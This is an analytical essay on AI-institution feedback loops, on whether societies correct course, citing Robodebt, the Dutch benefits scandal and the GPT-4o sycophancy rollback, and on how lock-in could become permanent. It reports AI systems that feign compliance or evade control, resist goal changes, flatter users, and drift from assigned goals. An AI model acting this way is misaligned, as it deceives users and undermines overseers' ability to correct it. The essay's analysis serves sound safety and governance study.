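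However, the case without other rewards is pessimistic. If people also rewarded helpful instances in normal times, with the same 90% accuracy, a reward worth 6.25% of an instance's normal resources would make up for what it loses by helping. In the model, lineages that always help then have the advantage, whatever their ability to restore themselves. Small, accurately targeted rewards could therefore do more than dependence to keep instances helpful. People would need the resources to provide them, which again depends on ownership and taxation.

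Careful targeting also requires checking whether an AI system really helps people. This takes time and money, but everybody benefits from the good behaviour that results. Careful targeting is therefore a *public good*, like clean air, and people are tempted to leave it to others. If careful people target with 90% accuracy and everyone else restores instances at random, at least 69% of people in the example have to be careful before any helpful behaviour is worthwhile.

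In the model, if careful people gain nothing extra from their effort, they always lose out and careful targeting disappears. If they keep some of the benefit for themselves, the practice spreads when they start above a critical number, because their care makes AI systems more helpful, which makes care more rewarding. Below that number, it dies out. The model treats being careful as a trait that people inherit, which makes the problem look harder than it is. Societies often pay for public goods through taxes, and a government could fund inspectors for AI systems as it does for food, although this would mean relying more on the state.

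Helpful behaviour can survive and still be too rare for people to thrive. In one set of 1,000 simulations, AI systems had to help at least 32% of the time to keep the human population growing in the long run. The simulations had the same settings and starting point, and differed only in when shocks happened. Helping reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of them. Early shocks slowed the growth of AI and gave people time to build their capacity to restore it, which made helping more worthwhile. In simulations with few early shocks, the opposite could happen. But if AI systems can't restore themselves at all, their numbers fall when people's do, and in the model this prevents them from driving people to extinction.

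People can also control AI systems directly by refusing to deploy those that behave badly. If the penalties are too harsh and the inspections imperfect, selection may favour systems that only appear to comply or that evade control. Good behaviour produced by control also may not last. If people stop both penalising and targeting, and there are 50 AI generations to each human one, the size of a lineage that always helps, relative to one that never helps, falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation.

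### How far to trust the model

Nobody has measured the quantities in the formula for real AI systems. The value of *p* could correspond to anything from a rare disaster to a routine server failure, and both *p* and *c* depend on how long a generation is. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

The hedge also relies on instances in a lineage acting independently, so that some help while others don't. If all the copies had to act alike, the lineage couldn't mix the two, and with the numbers in the example it would do best by never helping. Real copies of a model share their weights and often their instructions, so their behavior probably falls between these two cases.

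This kind of selection may also be slow. In three simulated cases, getting close to the favoured share typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year. Most of the paper's results assume that AI systems have already made this adjustment. In that time, companies would retrain and replace their models many times, for reasons that have little to do with who restored them after a failure. A company can also deliberately change its models' behaviour within months, in either direction. Whether AI systems help people will probably depend much more on what companies, customers and regulators reward than on selection between lineages.

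## Do societies correct course, and how quickly?

Companies, voters and regulators can change how an AI system behaves within months if they notice a problem and agree to act on it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of a gradual loss of control, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, cover the feedback that makes matters worse but omit corrections like these, which would slow the loss.

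Jedlička expects people to argue about what AI is doing to them, form movements for and against it, and sometimes fight. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Forecasts can provoke resistance before the harm arrives, and if enough people believe that AI will push them aside, their response may prevent it.

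This makes resistance likely, but not necessarily effective. The loom-breakers had little lasting impact. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen whatever it attacked, and that past escapes are weak evidence about AI because of survivorship bias. People may also organise to defend AI. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or affections tie them to the technology.

In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Clarke (2020) asks why people might fail to correct course even when some of them see the problem. Clarke starts from Christiano's scenario, in which AI systems pursue measurable goals, and describes five obstacles. Anyone who gives up such a system alone falls behind competitors. People who profit from such systems lobby against restrictions. It may be unclear whether things are going badly, since the measured results look good. Society may come to depend on the systems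 and lose the skills to replace them. The systems may also resist, because changing their goals would lower their scores.

Clarke suggests that the last two obstacles could make a delay permanent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment that they were the main reasons to expect lock-in.

One of Clarke's historical examples is the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had good reason to sell land to the British for guns, because rivals devastated tribes without them. Together, the sales helped the British gain enough power to break their agreements and confiscate more land. Clarke chose examples in which the obstacles kept societies from correcting course, and suggests looking for others in which they didn't. In the three cases below, people eventually stopped the harmful practice, so we can see what delayed them and for how long.

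### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated search for welfare overpayments that became known as Robodebt. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when they claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. Averaging their income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000. Anyone who could not explain the difference, sometimes for a job they had held years earlier, got a bill. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected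 about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The formula did not adapt, and any feedback came through the budget. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Wrong debts brought in money when people paid them, just as correct ones did, so more careful checking would probably have looked like a failure to save.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be lawful, because the law referred to what people actually earned each fortnight. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing saying that the department thought the law would have to change. The proposal that went to cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging and said no new law was needed. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark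 Withnell, an official at the agency that ran the scheme, had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the two organisations prepared the proposal.

By the end of 2016 the errors had drawn public criticism, and in January 2017 the agency paused the scheme to make improvements. The scheme resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded in April that it followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The review should have worked as balancing feedback, but it helped justify the scheme for another two and a half years. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) imply that about 81% of the 1.15 million reviews of people's income came after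 the start of 2017.

Some people won their cases, and the welfare appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, but Robodebt continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing such rulings and bringing the important ones to senior officials' attention, which suggests that many had gone unnoticed beyond the individual cases.

Litigation ended the scheme. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of it broke the law. In November, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient, the government conceded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The concession came about five years after the lawyers' first warning and three years after the public criticism.

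The government later refunded nearly all the money it had collected. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a further A$112 million for the people affected. The judge saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The government elected in 2022 set up the royal commission, which uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen before. In June 2026 the court approved up to A$548.5 million more, including costs. The administrators expect to make the last payments by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

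### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who went to court got much less help. The Netherlands pays parents a childcare allowance, and from about 2009 politicians pressed the tax office to catch people who cheated. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, describes how officials came to treat ordinary mistakes as fraud. Under an "all or nothing" rule, a parent who had made one error could have to repay the whole allowance. Officials acted against whole groups of parents at once, accepting the risk that some had done nothing wrong. They also refused payment plans to parents they accused of malice or gross negligence.

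It is hard to tell how much the software contributed. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the tax office used data on dual nationality in an automatic risk classification and should have deleted that data by January 2014. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that more than 1.4 million people were still registered as dual nationals in May 2018. The tax office also kept a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). But the inquiry's terms of reference excluded blacklists and risk profiles, so it did not estimate how many parents got into trouble because of a computer's score.

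Officials at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who had not understood the rules. Four years later, the National Ombudsman reported on several hundred families who had lost their allowance. The government treated this as an isolated case and considered its problems already solved.

The law had no hardship clause, more than one ministry was responsible, and parliament repeatedly received late, incomplete or wrong information. Officials also feared the cost and bad publicity of putting things right. For parents, the courts were probably the worst obstacle. The Dutch House of Representatives found that, until October 2019, administrative judges helped to keep up an approach harsher than the law required.

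The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, then abandoned the "all or nothing" reading. Further investigations showed that the problem affected far more people than the families in the Ombudsman's report. The inquiry followed in 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. DutchNews (2021) reported that officials had labelled at least 10,000 people fraudsters and that the government had promised each family at least €30,000.

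The practice ended six years after the officials' warning, but repairing the damage has taken longer, and for some families the correction came too late to restore what they had lost. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that many parents were still waiting for effective compensation in early 2024, and one couple were still trying to get their children back from foster care. The authorities had removed between 2,000 and 3,000 children from their homes after demanding money from the parents. According to DutchNews' *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025), a special committee spoke to 35 children and 61 parents and concluded that none of these children would have gone into care if someone had dealt with the effects of the accusations earlier. The participants were volunteers, so this may not hold for the thousands of other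 children.

Robodebt and the Dutch system are good evidence of how long an institution can keep pursuing a harmful objective after people have pointed out the harm. But both systems were simple and adapted little, if at all, so they are much weaker evidence about loops in which people and AI systems change each other.

### GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and endorsed even their bad ideas. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreement, and the new signal had weakened an older one that limited flattery.

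Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. This was a small instance of Clarke's third obstacle, in which good measurements make it hard to argue that something is wrong. Users posted examples of the flattery over the following weekend, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

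OpenAI could move this fast because it didn't need anyone's permission and still had the old version. The flattery was also crude enough for ordinary users to recognise. A subtler bias would have been harder to spot, and the Claude ratings suggest that users might have approved of it.

Withdrawing the whole model was harder. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. It also made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some of those users protested again.

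These protests fit Jedlička's account better than Clarke's. Clarke worried that AI systems would oppose their own replacement, but here loyal users opposed it without any help from the model. They delayed GPT-4o's removal by six months and influenced its successor. This doesn't show that GPT-4o had manipulated anyone. People may have liked its tone or found it useful, and they were worse off without it.

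| Case | First internal warning | Public criticism | End of the practice | Time from public criticism to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Late 2014 | Late 2016 | November 2019 | About 3 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | August 2013 | August 2017 | October 2019 | About 2 years |
| GPT-4o update | Before release in April 2025 | Late April 2025 | Late April 2025 | A few days |

Facebook took two to three years to correct its 2018 ranking change after employees warned about it, so a private company isn't always quick. The delays in the table are probably shorter than usual, because the table can't include harmful systems that nobody has exposed.

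### AI politics in 2026

Changing the direction of a whole industry is much harder than fixing a single system. The United States in 2026 is an early test of whether people will try to do it.

AI became an issue in the 2026 midterm elections. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress.

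The AI industry entered the campaign with plenty of money, through funds such as Leading the Future. But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the publication Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well. It also judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The groups' records are therefore weak evidence of what voters want from AI policy, because a group can look successful by backing candidates who would have won anyway.

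Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development if necessary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk supported him. This makes sense given Clarke's first obstacle, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, so its head may prefer a rule that slows everyone. However, such statements require little of the companies until there is a rule to obey, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

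In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that companies bend rules to their own advantage, such as by keeping out smaller competitors, but Clarke applies it to companies that lobby to prevent rules. The industry gave some grounds for both suspicions in 2026, when its leaders asked for regulation while its campaign groups spent money on elections.

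Trump's position moved back and forth. He called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September, according to the Associated Press, and announced a task force on AI in October. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails". Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

By early December, the concern had produced little new federal law. Congress had not enacted Amodei's proposals or a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI. According to Transformer, the election had made strong legislation much more likely, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Elsewhere, some rules already bind companies. Jedlička cites the European Union's 2024 AI law and China's 2023 rules,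 and expects countries to keep diverging. This divergence is a reason to doubt that every society would lose control in the same way, though a country with strict rules may still depend on AI systems from a country without them.

The events of 2026 support Jedlička's claim that people won't simply watch, but they don't yet show that public concern can change what AI companies do. Voters' concerns also affect what kind of rules follow. A law about electricity bills or children's chatbots could be worthwhile and still do nothing about companies that retrain their models on behaviour those models have influenced.

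### Would the same corrections still work?

In all three cases, people could check the system against something it had not produced. Robodebt's victims had payslips, lawyers had the text of the law, and many of GPT-4o's users could tell that their ideas didn't deserve the praise. The exam board in the essay example had given up this kind of check.

Evidence alone did little. Australian officials, for example, had it before they started. Institutions corrected course when the evidence reached someone who had both the power and a reason to order a stop. The Australian government stopped because it expected to lose a court case. In the Netherlands, judges had to change their minds first, and OpenAI acted only after it was embarrassed in front of customers.

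Stopping was then fairly easy. Australia went on paying welfare without income averaging, the Dutch could assess allowances proportionally, and OpenAI had an older model ready. Dependency, which worries Clarke and Shah most, was barely a factor. Incentives and ambiguity were enough to keep the two benefit schemes going for years, but not permanently. This fits Clarke's view of how the obstacles differ, although none of the cases shows what happens when an institution can't function without its AI system.

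There are already hints of how correcting course could become harder. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), on a second parliamentary inquiry, describes how digitisation and budget cuts reduced access to help for people who struggled with forms. If an agency replaced most of its caseworkers with AI, it could not bring them back in a week. Independent checks might also weaken. If a tribunal and an ombudsman used AI systems trained on a department's past decisions, they might repeat the department's mistakes and treat the agreement as confirmation that the decisions were right.

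AI could also make correction easier. The judge in the 2021 Robodebt case noted that many of those affected were poorly equipped to challenge a debt. A capable AI assistant could have explained income averaging to them, helped them appeal, and helped their lawyers search thousands of documents. More appeals would not have been enough, given how the government responded to the ones it lost, but they would have made the problem harder to dismiss as a few isolated errors.

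The speed of the loop may matter more than any of this. Clarke points out that when harm builds up quickly, people are more likely to notice it but have less time to respond. Suppose a loop has a gain of 1.2 per round of retraining, and correction takes three years, as it did after the public criticism of Robodebt. In that time, a small push grows to 1.7 times its original size with one round a year, and to almost nine times with four. Courts and parliaments would then face a much larger problem, and more people would have built their lives around it.

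## Could lock-in become permanent?

Robodebt lasted four years, and Britain's small coal wagons lasted for decades. Some writers think advanced AI could make an institution last for millions of years. The experiments and historical cases in earlier sections provide very little evidence about lock-in on that timescale.

An institution with a 1% chance of ending each year lasts about a century on average. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk of about 1 in 1.4 million, which would require nearly everything that has brought down institutions in the past to stop happening.

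### How an institution could outlast its founders

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make permanent lock-in technically possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument has three steps, and they say little about how likely people are to carry them out.

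The first step is to preserve the institution's values as information. A written law doesn't record what its drafters would have thought about new problems. An AI system that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders could give an answer, and engineers could keep several copies of the system. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage at any given point in the file. If engineers repair that point by using the version most copies share, the result is wrong about once in 100,000 cases with five copies, and about once in 2 billion with eleven. These rates hold only if the copies fail independently, so engineers should store them far apart.

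Next, AI systems have to carry out those values faithfully. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only an easier version of alignment, since AI systems of roughly human ability would be enough. These systems could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban competing ones. To guard against changes in their values, the institution could restart them from saved versions, have fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and settle disagreements by majority vote.

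The third step is to prevent disruption, which requires an institution with no serious military or economic rival. It would have the resources to have an AI system watch every person, though this would probably be unnecessary. It might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space.

Together, these steps would remove the main historical sources of change.

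| Source of change | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing and succession | New leaders changed communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| Rebellion | Soldiers joined coups or let them happen | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and officials |
| Outside intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A dominant institution has no strong rivals |
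| New technologies and ideas | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Inventions run out, or the institution stops them |
| Natural disasters | Droughts and disease weakened governments | The institution keeps copies in many places and energy sources that don't need sunlight |

Removing just one of these threats might achieve little. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if dictators did not age. They also cite an estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. At that rate, an institution as fragile as humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years, even if nothing else threatened it, so one likely to last that long would have to be considerably more resilient.

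### More ways for early choices to last

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, adds several ways lock-in could last. People in power might live indefinitely, design successors who share their values, or edit their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could choose to become so certain of a faith that no evidence would ever change their mind.

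Other mechanisms would reduce disruption. Once people had discovered nearly every possible technology, new inventions would no longer upset the balance of power. One group might come to control most of the world. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that several groups could each keep what they had. MacAskill thinks star systems could be this easy to defend, in which case the first division of space might last indefinitely.

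Rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. A government that was fairly sure of staying in power for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling and the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each one, it has about a one in six chance of surviving 17 periods, which cover more than a million years. If every period lasted ten years, it would have about a 0.5% chance of surviving even 500 years. The argument therefore depends on the periods continuing to lengthen, and MacAskill offers the doubling as an illustration, not an observed pattern.

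MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He still expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### Would the values stay the same?

Finnveden and colleagues are least certain about the second step. An AI system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and if its values are mixed in with its other knowledge, learning might change those values.

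Some early evidence on this comes from AI agents. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise the profits of a simulated investment fund, then pressured them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal. But when newer models took over from a drifted GPT-4o-mini agent and could see its history, several drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

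These simulations were short, and stronger models now exist, but the results still show a problem with restarting an AI system from a saved version. The fresh copy has to learn what has happened since, and the records it learns from may pass on the drift it is supposed to correct. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving several copies different summaries and letting them compare conclusions. That would help if one summary were slanted, but much less if all the records were slanted or if every copy accepted the same bad argument. Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so majority voting works less well for them than for damaged files, where the errors are independent.

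Even a perfectly copied rule can be interpreted in different ways. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five models judged whether chatbot answers complied with each of 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree unanimously in more than half the cases. Telling them how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly or broadly, generally reduced the disagreement. These results suggest that an institution could keep every word of its constitution but enforce it differently after replacing its AI system. They don't show that one model's interpretation would change over time, because the study compared different models.

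*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends adding human decisions about example cases, since principles alone don't determine how they should be interpreted. Finnveden and colleagues would go further by preserving the original AI judge, which the institution would restart and brief whenever a hard case arose. This seems like a good way to guard against gradual changes in how people read a text. It doesn't settle how an old value applies to a world the institution's founders never imagined, and a judge that learned enough to understand that world might no longer think like the original.

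An institution that feared drift enough could stop philosophical and technological progress, so that fewer new questions arose. This is why Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth. However, the second step then depends on the third, because only a dominant institution could stop progress everywhere.

The economist Robin Hanson raises a broader objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). Cities, firms and nations can outlive their founders, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, yet it "consistently rots". This often happens because the systems around it change, so the institution might prevent some of it by stopping change altogether. But Hanson's examples are still a good reason not to assume that an immortal system will have stable values.

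Finnveden and colleagues call the first and third steps solid and the second somewhat less certain, since they can't rule out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. They are more confident that such stability is at least plausible, which they define as a probability of 20% or more.

### What if nobody dominates?

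The third step applies only if an institution becomes dominant, and Hanson doubts that one would. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, since a government with complete control at home could still lose a war.

Karnofsky also gives reasons why competition might end. If AI sped up research enough, a lead of a few months could be worth centuries of ordinary progress. The major powers might also divide up space. MacAskill adds that countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty, if each could check what the other's systems were designed to do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such an agreement could last even if both sides came to regret it. These routes are plausible, but nobody has a good estimate of how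 likely they are, and Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his own reasoning.

Continued competition would not necessarily prevent permanent lock-in either. Karnofsky suggests that it could favour whoever worked hardest and fought most aggressively, until most of the galaxy belonged to beings that did little except gather resources. Individual societies would rise and fall, but that way of life would persist. This scenario is more relevant to unplanned feedback than one in which a dictator has a loyal army of AI systems, because no one would have to choose it.

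### Could unplanned feedback get there?

Most of these arguments concern people who deliberately build something to last. In the essay exam, nobody set out to preserve the layout. The contractor retrained the grader on recent essays without comparing it with the original, so the exam lacked the error correction that the first two steps rely on. Retraining could entrench the layout for years and then replace it with another.

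Such a loop would produce permanent lock-in only if its objective stayed misaligned through many generations of AI systems, and if reformers inside the institution, courts, governments and foreign competitors all failed to end it. They would have to keep failing for an extremely long time, even though nobody was deliberately blocking them. The dependence on AI that Kim and colleagues describe would make the loop harder to leave, but it wouldn't preserve any particular objective.

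*Here Are The Pathways* includes gradual disempowerment and the concentration of economic power among its routes to lock-in, and neither requires a ruler who plans it. Its example resembles the loop of automation and lobbying that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Such a loop could concentrate power, but it doesn't explain why power would stay concentrated for centuries. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that a gradual loss of control may be irreversible in extreme scenarios.

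*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a more specific reason, which is that once human institutions become weak enough, rebuilding them means taking money from AI systems that perform better, so rational institutions won't do it. This reasonably explains why recovery could be expensive. But the threshold is an assumption, and a government might decide to pay, as governments do for armies in peacetime. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still lists finding such tipping points as a research priority.

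Sienicki and Sienicki's strict test for permanence requires a separate explanation of why people could never regain their influence. Nobody has yet given a convincing explanation for unplanned feedback.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that values might settle without much effort if technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying, developers could easily align AI systems with any goal, and no goal gave AI systems an advantage over others. Whatever values people held by then might last, including values that earlier feedback had distorted. But the last condition is hard to reconcile with accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which companies and states that rely less on people outcompete the rest.

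A mixture of accident and intention seems more likely. Feedback could first change what people value and leave them dependent on AI systems, and then a government could deliberately make the result permanent. For example, after decades of AI grading, a ministry might believe that the approved layout was good writing and order AI systems to enforce it in every school. MacAskill thinks that rapid change would give leaders strong reasons to secure their power for a while, and that these temporary measures could become lasting. Smaller versions of the first stage have already happened, but nobody has shown that they lead to the second.

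### Making good things last

Permanence would be good if it protected the right things. Finnveden and colleagues give basic human rights as an example, and think some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. They also describe an institution that resists all changes except those that come from a few processes people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

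In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill had similarly argued that people need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. In a review of the book, Hanson warned that a central power strong enough to limit competition between values could itself lock values in. Good intentions don't remove this danger, because people may be wrong about what is good. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against trying to lock in today's best guesses about what is good, since they may contain errors we can't yet see.

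*Living constitutions* (2026) makes a related argument about the documents that guide AI models. If developers fix such a document during training, it will eventually misrepresent the society it is meant to reflect, and people in that society disagree from the start. The paper proposes carrying those disagreements from one version to the next instead of settling them once. The lasting part would then be people's ability to revise the document, and a government could protect that ability without deciding in advance what future versions should contain.

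## How could lock-in be detected while it can still be undone?

The essay grader's accuracy could look excellent every year while the approved layout spread. To find the problem, the exam board would have to measure how much the grader changes what pupils and teachers do, how much those changes alter the next version of the grader, and whether the changes in behaviour fade when people stop using the grader. The first two measurements together give the loop gain, and the third tests for hysteresis.

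### How far can a platform move people?

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a company's *performative power* as the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by changing its algorithm. On the invented video site, the company can set θ anywhere from 0 to 0.5. This choice can change each viewer's chance of watching by up to 12.5 percentage points when ε is 0.25 and 30 points when ε is 0.6. In the paper's model, personalisation raises performative power, while competition and other outside options lower it.

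Researchers can measure part of this power without the company's help. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, recruited more than 80 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. The extension covered about 57,000 searches over five months. On Google, the top result lost 42% of its clicks when the extension moved it down one place, and more than half when it moved down two. Also adding advertisements or shopping boxes raised the average loss to 66%. The researchers chose these changes because the European Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service.

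These figures are lower bounds, since Google could make many changes the extension did not try. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, gives the general proof for the effect of position. The experiment's main weakness for studying lock-in is that it measured clicks on single searches, so it can't show whether people would leave a search engine that ranked badly for a year, or whether their clicks would change its next version.

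### Leaving some people out

In a *random holdout*, an institution makes a randomly chosen share of its decisions without the AI system. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, explain why a hospital might need one. Doctors treat patients with high risk scores, so fewer of them fall ill, and a new score trained on the results underestimates their risk. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. Retraining might settle on a score of 30%, which prompts a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The score is then accurate and performatively stable, but the patient is worse off than with full treatment.

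With a holdout, the hospital trains the new score only on patients whose doctors never saw the old one. It can't use untreated patients whose doctors saw the old score, because the score may have influenced the decision not to treat them.

The paper works out how many people to hold out from a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A larger holdout makes the new score more accurate but deprives more people of a useful one. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best number was about 10,300, or 2.6%. The paper calculated this number partly from synthetic data, and no hospital tried it. It estimates that the holdout would cause at most a few dozen extra cases, out of about 8,200 in total. Under common assumptions, a population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large, so larger populations need a smaller percentage.

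Withholding a useful score from patients is ethically uncomfortable. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives give everyone a worse score, which is a good argument when the harm to each person is small. They concede that a hospital must accept a less accurate score if leaving even one patient unscored is unacceptable.

The main practical weakness of the holdout is that doctors may learn which factors affect the score and use them to judge unscored patients. A hospital could assign separate doctors to those patients, but that only works if these doctors haven't already picked up the same habit.

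### A holdout for the essay grader

Suppose 200,000 pupils in 2,000 schools sit the exam each year. The board randomly picks 4,000 scripts, and examiners mark them using the original guide, without seeing the grader's marks. The board then compares the average marks out of 100 (all the numbers are invented).

| Who marked the scripts | Scripts with the layout | Other scripts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
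| Grader | 68 | 56 | 12 |
| Examiners | 62 | 59 | 3 |

The examiners think the essays with the layout are slightly better, but the grader overvalues the layout by nine marks. If the grader and the examiners typically disagree by about ten marks on a script, this sample is large enough to measure the average bias to within about a mark.

This comparison can't show whether the grader made the layout popular, because every pupil expected a machine to mark the essay. To find out, the board has to hold out whole schools. It picks 100 at random and tells them two years ahead that people will mark their pupils' essays. If 50% of pupils there use the layout, compared with 80% elsewhere, the grader accounts for at least 30 percentage points. The true effect is probably larger, since teachers in the held-out schools read the same textbooks as everyone else.

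The contractor can then measure how the changed essays affect the next grader by training two trial versions, one on essays and marks from the held-out schools and one on the same number from ordinary schools. Suppose the first overvalues the layout by one mark and the second by eight. The seven-mark difference is the part of the original nine-mark bias that returned through the data, so the loop gain is seven divided by nine, or about 0.8. If nothing else adds to the bias, it should shrink with each retraining, but it would take about three rounds to halve.

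All of this depends on the examiners using the original guide. If they used the version that the board rewrote to match the grader, they might also favour the layout by 12 marks, and the measured bias would fall to zero without any improvement in the exam.

### Learning only from the people accepted

Some institutions see outcomes only for the people they accept. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer doesn't find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Researchers call outcome data with this gap *selective labels*. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining on such data can lead to the worst outcome possible under the model.

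Their example can be put in terms of 1,000 loan applicants, 900 in one group and 100 in another, all of whom would repay. The lender's model has one parameter, θ, which can't be negative. When θ is zero, the model treats the groups alike and the lender accepts everyone. At any higher value, the model favours the smaller group and the lender refuses the other 900.

If θ starts slightly above zero, the lender makes 100 loans and all 100 people repay. Retraining on those loans pushes θ to its maximum, because the records contain only successes from the favoured group. The lender keeps refusing 90% of applicants, and the model looks perfect on its records. If the lender could see whether each of the 1,000 applicants would have repaid, retraining would set θ to zero. Nobody changed their behaviour in response to the model, so the mistake comes entirely from the missing outcomes. The model is unusually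 crude, but even a better one would have no information about whether the 900 people refused would have repaid.

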